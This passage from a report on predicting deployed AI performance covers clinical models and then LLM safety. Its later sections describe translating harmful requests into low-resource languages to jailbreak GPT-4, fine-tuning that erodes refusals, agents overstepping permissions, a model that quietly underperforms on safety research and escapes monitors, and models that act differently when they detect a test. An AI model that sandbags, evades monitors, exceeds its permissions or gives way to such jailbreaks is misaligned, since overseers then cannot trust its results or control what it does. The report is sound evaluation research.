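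A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One cue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

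Zech and colleagues tested whether the network exploited this by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
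| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. In the original, unadjusted data, the network trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on just one (0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756). Pooling the hospitals mainly inflated the figure a developer would have published.

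Fuller documentation would have exposed that inflation, which a reader can detect from just the number of images and the prevalence at each hospital. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals and 20% of the images without pneumonia, so ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of (0.91 + 0.80) ÷ 2, or about 0.86. The 0.931 was therefore less impressive than it looked. Separate results for each hospital would also have shown this, without any calculation.

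A developer can't document the cues its model relies on if it hasn't noticed them. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues found out why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a network could use the difference between departments as well, and a table of results by hospital would not show it.

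Some misleading cues are present at every site. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube because a doctor has already treated the patient. A network that learned to detect tubes could pass external validation at every hospital that tested it, then miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients. A developer could report results separately for patients without tubes, but only after suspecting the problem and labeling which X-rays show tubes.

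### Habits of measurement

Lasko and colleagues point out that even specialists in the same field, trying to answer the same question about the same patient, disagree about which information is relevant. What they record also depends on practical matters, such as whether the patient came by ambulance and which team was on duty. Two hospitals that both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, may still give equivalent tests different codes. A model that uses only one hospital's code will treat the other hospital's results as missing.

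Lasko and colleagues don't consider it cheating for a model to use such information. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. But the meaning of an order changes from place to place, so it is useful to know how much worse a model performs when that meaning changes.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured this for models that predict, 48 hours after admission to intensive care, whether a patient will die in hospital. The simplest model mainly used the latest value of each measurement. A second also used trends and variability, such as whether blood pressure was falling. A third added how often and when staff took each measurement. Pike trained all three on 7,762 patients from one hospital, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and 43,878 patients from a database of 204 hospitals.

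| Information used | AUROC, same hospital | AUROC, 204 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

All three models did worse in the larger database. Adding trends still helped there, but adding measurement patterns no longer did. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, regardless of size, the patterns made the predictions slightly worse. A developer that tested only at its own hospital would have concluded that the patterns were an improvement.

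The result was different when Pike trained the models on the multi-hospital database. Measurement patterns then helped both at hospitals left out of training and at the single hospital from the first experiment, even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. But adding the single hospital's later patients to its training data gave no clear benefit at other hospitals. The variety of hospitals therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients, although the databases also differ in other ways that Pike could not separate out.

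Documents could easily include whether the model uses the number and timing of measurements and how many hospitals supplied the training data, and both facts would be useful. A deployer that learned that a model used measurement patterns from a single hospital could discount the gain the developer reported for them. It still couldn't tell whether its own measurement habits were close enough to the developer's for the patterns to help. Among the 79 larger hospitals in the database, the patterns helped at 57%.

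Local changes in recording can do more harm. Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements and compared the effect with deleting the same number at random. The extra loss in performance was over four times as large for the model with measurement patterns as for the model with trends alone. Real gaps in recording are seldom so neat, but a hospital where bedside measurements reach the electronic record late would have reason to prefer the simpler, trends-only model.

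A developer that has examined its data closely can describe them in great detail. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) presents models that predict which antibiotics will work against a patient's infection, built using records from four American medical centres. Laboratories don't test every drug against every sample, so some labels were inferred from other test results using rules. The paper gives the share of inferred labels at each centre, which ranged from 7% to 21%. A deployer could compare this with its own laboratory's practice.

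The same paper describes a fault that the developers could find only by working with the records. They wanted to know how long before a laboratory culture each patient had last taken an antibiotic. The data files listed same-day records first, so taking the first entry for each patient picked up drugs given on the day of the culture, possibly after the doctor had ordered the culture. At Stanford, 54% of orders appeared to be for patients who had received an antibiotic that day. After the developers removed same-day records, the median time since the last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days. If they had missed the fault, they could have described this input in good faith as "days since last antibiotic", and readers would not have known that the description was wrong.

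### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also read its inputs correctly and still fall short because of the conditions in which people use it. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had done very well on stored images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) then examined how nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

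As a sensible precaution, the system rejected photographs too poor to grade. The clinics often lacked a properly dark room, and in the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Nurses then had to retake the pictures or refer patients to a specialist, sometimes far away, even when they could see no sign of disease. The clinics also had to upload every image, so slow internet connections held up the queue.

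None of this shows up in a sensitivity calculated from gradable images. If a system detects 90% of cases in the images it accepts, but rejects 21% of images from sick and healthy patients alike, it identifies only about 71% of all cases on its own. The clinic has to handle the patients with rejected images another way, and that may be most of the work.

Documentation would have helped somewhat. A developer can state its rule for rejecting images, the rejection rate in its own tests, the lighting the camera needs and the connection speed the system needs. The clinics knew their own rooms and internet service, so they could have foreseen trouble, but they could hardly have predicted a rejection rate of 21%, because it depended on how their nurses took photographs on a busy day.

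In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported later results from Thailand, where the system was used at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme. It had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists who reviewed the images had a sensitivity of 85% and about the same specificity. The published accuracy was therefore a fair guide to how well the system read a good photograph, but it was little help in predicting how smoothly a clinic could run it.

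Other models have also moved successfully from stored to live data. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Models Accurately Predict Clinical Risks in Multiple Hospitals Using Live Data* describes models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury that performed well in the live systems of three hospitals. Those models took their inputs from existing records, so they did not depend on anyone learning to take usable photographs.

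### The kidney model and the missing women

Sometimes documents disclose a weakness, but readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. In 2019, Google's subsidiary DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) presented a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Their paper reported that only 6.38% of patients in the data were women and that the model performed worse for them. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* notes that the finding about performance covered only the less severe stages of the injury.

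In 2022, Jie Cao and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested the explanation most readers would assume, that DeepMind's model did badly for women because it was trained on too few of them. They didn't have the model, so they reconstructed parts of it as a set of 160 decision trees. According to the university's news article about the study, *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the data covered 278,813 stays at 118 VA hospitals and 165,359 stays at the university's own. The reconstructed model did worse for women among both the VA and university patients. For the most severe kidney injury, the AUROC was about 0.84 in men and 0.71 in women.

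Cao's team then added ten more trees, trained on Michigan's patients, who included far more women. This largely closed the gap between men and women at Michigan, but the gap widened slightly among veterans, with scores of just under 0.83 for men and around 0.69 for women. The team also matched women from the two health systems on recorded characteristics, and the difference in performance remained. They concluded that the VA probably treats women differently from men in ways that affect the data.

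The low share of women is therefore not an adequate explanation. The original data included about 45,000 women, or 6.38% of roughly 700,000 patients. But the evidence for different treatment is indirect, because nobody measured how VA doctors treated women, and matching can't remove differences that the records don't contain. The extra women were also Michigan patients, so the study doesn't show what adding more women veterans would have done.

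Other research confirms that the make-up of the training data is a weak guide to whether a model will transfer. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* trained its intensive-care models on one sex, tested them on the other, and found no problem after correcting for differences in prevalence. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* did the same for liver cancer, and the AUROC of a model trained on men fell from 0.927 in men to 0.834 in women. A reader who knew only that each model was trained on one sex could not have predicted which would transfer.

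DeepMind's disclosure was still a valuable and correct warning that the model would be less accurate for women. The measured result for women deserved more attention than the percentage of women in the data. More detail about who was in the training data would not have revealed the cause or shown whether adding a hospital's own patients would help. Results by sex from a second health system would have been much more informative.

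### One recipe, many models

Chance can cause failure too, as well as the data and the setting, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training a neural network usually begins from random numbers, and a value called the seed determines which ones. Two developers who used the same data and code but different seeds would get different models. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on the original test but behave differently elsewhere.

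D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random start of the final training stage. They then tested the versions on images from a type of camera not used in training. AUROC varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287, compared with 3,712) does not fully explain the difference. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A full description of how the developer trained them would have been the same for both.

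D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with DeepMind's kidney model, training 15 versions from five seeds and three network designs. All the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main test measure. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly related to kidney injury. Doctors often order extra tests, at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so both changes removed clues about what the doctors thought. Performance dropped, and the versions' results differed more. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. A version trained without any times did just as well on the ordinary test, so the model did not need to rely on the time of day.

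The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. The difference looked systematic for only one skin type, a fairly dark one that made up a fifth of the test images, and the researchers called that result exploratory.

Ordinary photographs allowed a more precise measurement of the effect. Fifty versions of one image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on the normal test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A version's score on the normal test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated one.

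Language models behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

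Three more recent studies of language models also examined seeds, though none directly repeats that experiment. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models' predictions diverged early in training and later converged again, but smaller models' predictions never reconverged. Models agreed most on common words and least on rare ones, so an organisation whose texts contain many unusual terms has less reason to assume that the seed doesn't matter.

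*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It tested models trained from three seeds on grammar, under thousands of combinations of conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the gap exceeded 0.16 in only a tenth of cases. The largest gaps tended to occur on tests where the models were weak anyway. This fits the earlier findings reasonably well, since D'Amour and colleagues also found close agreement on the ordinary test and disagreement under unfamiliar conditions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs that others can use to study the question, but the largest of these models has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

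A deployer therefore can't determine how a model will behave from a datasheet and a description of the training method, however complete they are. A developer can instead document stress tests, which try the finished model under deliberately changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues emphasize that the results describe one trained model, not the method that produced it. If the developer retrains the model with a new seed, the old results may no longer apply, even if its name and standard test score stay the same. The same could happen when a hospital tunes a model on its own records. A deployer should therefore check that the tests were run on the exact version it will receive.

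Stress tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. In the language experiments, a version's result on one test was usually a poor guide to its result on another. The developer of the eye model needed pictures from the fifth camera to discover that its versions disagreed, and a clinic with a sixth type of camera would need pictures from that one to learn whether they disagree there too.

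### Use that changes the data

Once a hospital starts using a model, staff act on its output, which changes patient outcomes. In the first table of this report, the model flagged 260 of 1,000 patients, including 80 of the 100 who would develop the complication. Suppose nurses respond to every alert and early treatment prevents half of those 80 cases.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
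| Patients with the complication | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 31% | 15% |

The model has prevented 40 complications, but all its figures look worse. A hospital that judged it by the published sensitivity of 80% might switch it off. Retraining could be more serious. If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it would learn that such patients seldom develop the complication, and it might stop flagging the people its alerts had protected.

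Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. For example, they can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as signs of sepsis, as may have happened in Houston. If a model uses test orders as an input, an alert that leads a doctor to order more tests can also raise the patient's next score. Lasko and colleagues mention such feedback loops as a risk for any model that uses clinicians' decisions as predictors.

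Many validation studies avoid these effects by hiding the scores from staff, as the researchers at Tufts did. A developer could at least report whether staff saw the alerts during each test and what treatment patients received afterwards. A deployer could then avoid comparing its live results with results from tests that hid the alerts, but it still could not predict how its own nurses would respond or how much their response would help patients.

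A decline after launch also doesn't prove that the alerts caused it. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained antibiotic models on earlier records and tested them on later ones. Across 21 comparisons, the AUROC was about 0.04 lower than when they mixed the periods, even though doctors weren't yet using these research models. To separate the effect of the alerts from ordinary change, a hospital needs a comparison group of patients whose alerts stay hidden.

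### A model that transferred anyway

Documents can also make a reader too pessimistic about transfer. *Validation of a cancer population derived AKI machine learning algorithm* took a kidney injury model developed on inpatients and outpatients at the Christie, a cancer hospital in Manchester, and tested it on general intensive care patients in an American database. The model performed about as well as models built on that database.

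A description of the training data would have given a reader little reason to expect this. The patients had different illnesses, many weren't in hospital, and kidney injury was much less common among them. Clinicians rating the similarity of the two populations would surely have called them distantly related, and anyone going by the usual losses for such pairs would have predicted a substantial drop.

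One fact did suggest, correctly, that the Christie's model would transfer. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from changes in creatinine, a substance measured in the blood, so the label depends less on opinion and billing than a label for sepsis does. But other kidney models with the same kind of label transferred badly. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) tested one across six American health systems and found that its performance was likely to fall at new sites because the risk factors differed between populations. A clear definition of the outcome was therefore not enough to predict whether a kidney model would transfer.

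The X-ray experiment offers slightly better grounds for a forecast. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network's AUROC barely changed in Indiana (0.74 and 0.73). A document that reported the equal rates would have given good reason to expect this result, but would not have guaranteed it. A network trained only on NIH images also had no differences between hospitals to exploit, yet its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.70 at Mount Sinai.

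## Forecasting the performance and safety of general-purpose models

The X-ray study reported how many images each hospital supplied and how common pneumonia was there, which gave readers facts they could use in a forecast. A company that wants a large language model to answer its customers' questions will rarely find such facts about the training data. It also has to decide what to forecast, because a language model responds to whatever people type and companies differ on what makes a good answer. A sepsis model, by contrast, predicts one outcome from a fixed list of inputs.

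The company also builds part of the system. It writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), connects it to internal documents and may let it use tools, such as software that issues refunds. Komarla and Szymanski's *MERCI Cards* (2026), a method they applied to AI in criminal justice, asks the deploying team to record the model, prompt and supporting documents together and score them as one configuration. They note that a test must include the supporting documents to compare deployments rather than just models. A developer normally publishes only test results without the company's documents, because it doesn't have them.

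### What developers disclose about data and use

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 facts they could disclose about their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall probably reflects tougher questions, since only nine of the 100 stayed the same. Scores on the topics that matter most to deployers vary widely.

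| Topic | Average score | What the facts would help a deployer judge |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Whether the sources resemble its own material |
| Size, languages and subjects of the data | 15% | Whether the data cover its customers' languages and questions |
| How people use the model | 25% | Whether others already use it for similar work |
| Who uses it, and in which products | 29% | Where to look for experience with it |
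| Safeguards for deployers | 75% | Which protections it can add |

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the facts in the second row, while IBM disclosed all of them, so the choice of supplier matters. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing power and other ingredients.

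Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model has already seen many of the questions, its score partly measures memory, and a deployer whose customers ask new questions should expect the model to do worse.

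A developer can look much more open in one audit than in another. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index, but Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated its documentation about 80% complete. They assessed a later model and gave 45% of the weight to safety topics, which xAI covers at length. They also used language models to judge whether public documents addressed each topic, whereas Wan and colleagues asked for specific facts about data, computing and use. A deployer should therefore look up the facts it needs instead of relying on an overall transparency score.

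### Forecasting scores from descriptions and ability profiles

Developers report performance mostly as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A company's own questions are in effect a new benchmark that nobody has run. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written description is enough to forecast the score on an unfamiliar benchmark. They collected 2,290 published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, a language model described the task, data and testing method, omitting the benchmark's name and any scores. Several other language models then forecast the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

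GPT-5 gave the best forecasts, with an average error of 14.8 points on the results from 2025. Guessing the overall average every time would have missed by 23.0 points. Seven doctoral students, who each forecast 20 scores, missed by 19.6 points on average. The descriptions clearly helped GPT-5, but if it forecast 75% for a help desk, the true figure could easily be 60% or 90%. It was better at judging which of two sets of questions would be harder, especially when the true scores were far apart. A company could use such forecasts to decide which kinds of customer question to worry about first.

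Forecasts improve considerably when some of the model's other scores are known. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used five known scores to forecast the remaining ones for 27 newly released models, with a median error of 4.83 points. However, the method relies on similar models' scores on the benchmark being forecast, and no model has yet taken a test of the company's own questions.

A method that rates questions and models on the same scales avoids this problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding what other people believe. Ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on those questions.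 A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

For example, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model, using the ratings as inputs. The AUROCs below measure how well each predictor ranked questions the model got right above those it got wrong.

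| Questions being forecast | Average AUROC | Average gap between predicted and observed success |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the predictor | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The profiles are a large improvement on a published average, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of success. Their 4-point gap on new benchmarks isn't comparable with the 14.8 points from written descriptions, because it pools questions from many benchmarks, so overestimates on some may cancel underestimates on others.

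Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were harder to forecast. The AUROC of forecasts for OpenAI's o1 dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's dropped only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection had too few very hard questions. That shortage would be more serious for the stronger models of 2026.

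The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. A follow-up, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), measures what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

If developers published ability profiles and the predictors built from them, a company could rate its own questions with the public rubrics and forecast the model's results without running it. This would be much like correcting a clinical model for case mix, and would require a similar assumption, that the model does equally well on any two questions with the same ratings.

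*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used facts about models and languages to forecast maths scores in languages left out of the calculation. It predicted the average score of all models in a new language to within 3.2 points. For one particular model in that language, the error was about 6 points and sometimes far larger. Apertus-70B, for instance, scored 23% in English, when its size and the features of the language implied 75%. The language features accounted for 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the differences in how individual models performed in particular languages. A company needs this harder kind of forecast, for the one model it plans to use.

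Scores also go out of date as the world changes, even if the model does not. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets spanning several years. Older results predicted later performance less well than recent ones and led to very large errors more often. On a coding benchmark that adds new problems over time, the error in forecasting the next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to twelve. A deployer should therefore check the dates of both the test questions and the model.

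### How the test setup changes the score

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so a buyer could rank either model higher, depending on which Astra score they had read.

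Both Astra figures are correct. The higher one shows what the model can do with a setup adapted to it, and the lower one is better for comparing the model with others. A company's own software will differ from both setups, so to make a forecast, the company needs to know what the adapted setup contained and whether its engineers could build something similar.

Developers often omit details of how they tested a model. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose in *EvalCards* that every score be reported with its metric, its prompt and the number of worked examples the model saw first. When they filled in their form for a small Qwen model, they had to leave the metric blank for six of its 11 results and had no safety results to enter. They also warn that a claim to support many languages doesn't show which ones the developer tested.

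It may be possible to forecast how a coding agent's setup affects its performance. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that the model and the scaffold contribute roughly separately to performance, and that adding their contributions gives a good estimate for an untried combination. This estimate, made without running any tasks on the new combination, was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. But it requires earlier results for both the model and the scaffold, and a company that has written its own scaffold has no such results for it.

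Most published scores also come from a single attempt at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of each question. A help desk gets the same question in many wordings, so a deployer who saw only the single-attempt score would expect about three unreliable topics in 100 when there may be 14. The questions came from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

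Performance can drop much further when people use a model to help them. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers also asked 1,298 members of the British public to work through the scenarios, some with a model's help and some with whatever they would normally use at home. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the other group.

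The models had enough medical knowledge, but participants often left out important symptoms or did not adopt a correct suggestion. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Still, the score of a model alone is close to an upper limit on how well a service can perform when untrained people have to describe the problem. Developers could help by reporting results with real users, as the study of Thai eye clinics did for nurses.

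### Why safety figures may not carry over

System cards report how often a model refuses harmful requests or behaves badly in tests, but these figures are less common than performance scores. In the 2025 index, only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

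A company that fine-tunes a model changes the model the developer tested. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that even ordinary, harmless training examples could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on topics unrelated to the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave almost none.

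This effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data were for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code was the same, so even a deployer that described its fine-tuning data as "code with security flaws" would not have known which result to expect.

A model's safety can also vary by language. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a usable harmful answer to at least one translation, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 79% figure is weak evidence about current models. But that model's refusal rate in English did not predict its behaviour in Zulu, so a company with customers in several languages needs a separate refusal rate for each.

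Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If an agent oversteps its permissions in 1% of steps, and each step is independent, it will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step tasks. Real steps are not independent, because a stuck agent may keep trying riskier methods. OpenAI tests for this with difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the live product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test in light of an earlier incident involving the model repository Hugging Face. Documents written before the test existed could not have included either figure.

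A model's performance can also depend on the stated purpose of a task. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as AI capabilities research, but about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model's output did not indicate that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so its results would not have predicted the gap in its successor.

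The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, such as doubts about teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and the study doesn't show whether other kinds of work have the same effect. An ordinary coding score could overestimate the model's performance for a deployer whose work might raise similar doubts, such as a security firm, and the deployer's staff might not notice.

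### Models that recognise a test

All these safety figures depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which is becoming harder to defend. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that the situation may be a test. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra did so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so the true rate of test awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra early, concluded that this made its tests less informative.

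Help Net Security (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it treats 90% of test conversations as tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 0.3%. If it treats only 5% of customers' conversations as tests, the rate in use will be 1.9%, more than six times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.3% estimate more precise. Nobody knows the true values for any model, and a model may well behave the same in both situations.

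A developer could report misbehaviour separately for conversations where the model's written reasoning mentions testing and those where it doesn't. This would help somewhat, although it would miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it in that reasoning. Developers could also make tests look like ordinary use.

### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI has tried that remedy in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers take past conversations between users and an older model, with measures to protect privacy, and have the new model write its own replies. They count how often these replies show each kind of misbehaviour, then compare this forecast with the same count in real conversations after release.

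The researchers applied the method to four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at any usage data, which is a stricter test than most clinical forecasts have faced.

The forecasts were useful but rough. According to OpenAI's summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time. In 8 of 11 cases, its estimate was also closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was. A result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in nine, so this second result is weak evidence by itself.

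The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten. The results were more mixed when the researchers included misbehaviour whose rate had hardly changed, because the previous model's rate is already a good forecast in those cases. Nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so a reader shouldn't expect the 92% to apply to every category.

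The method also partly addresses the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. In the simulated conversations, the models mentioned being tested about as often as in real use, but they mentioned it much more often in traditional tests. The simulation can also find problems that nobody has thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. An automated review of simulated conversations would have caught this before release.

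Suppose OpenAI publishes a forecast of 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, and a company expects a million conversations a year. The forecast implies 100 cases. If it is off by a factor of 1.5, the actual number would be 67 or 150. If it is off by a factor of ten, the number would be 10 or 1,000. A company that can cope with 150 cases but not 1,000 would still have to consider how large the worst forecast errors are.

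This calculation also assumes that the company's conversations resemble those of all OpenAI's users. If the misbehaviour occurs mainly in coding tasks, a help desk will see less of it than forecast, and a software firm will see more. With separate rates for each kind of use, a company could reweight the forecast to match its own mix, but this would not account for its prompt and tools. Even OpenAI finds it hard to simulate tool responses realistically, and it knows nothing about a company's private refund system.

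OpenAI's forecasts worked because its researchers ran the new model on conversations from the setting they wanted to predict. A reader of the system card can see the result but can't repeat the calculation without similar conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ask whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They point out that handwritten test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. Public conversations should be more natural, but the people who agree to share them may use a model differently from a company's customers.

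### Which clinical methods still work

The correction for prevalence also applies to safety filters. Suppose a developer reports that its filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, only about 8% of flagged requests will be harmful, and staff who review them will spend most of their time on false alarms. On a service where one request in 20 is harmful, about 83% of flagged requests will be harmful. A company that knows roughly what share of its requests are harmful can calculate this figure from the developer's documentation.

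The calculation holds the 90% fixed, but some users of language models reword harmful requests until a filter lets one through, whereas patients don't try to evade a sepsis model. The share of harmful requests caught can therefore fall after release even if the filter and the mix of users stay the same. A developer's test against skilled attackers shows the worst case better than an average over ordinary requests does, although new attacks may appear later.

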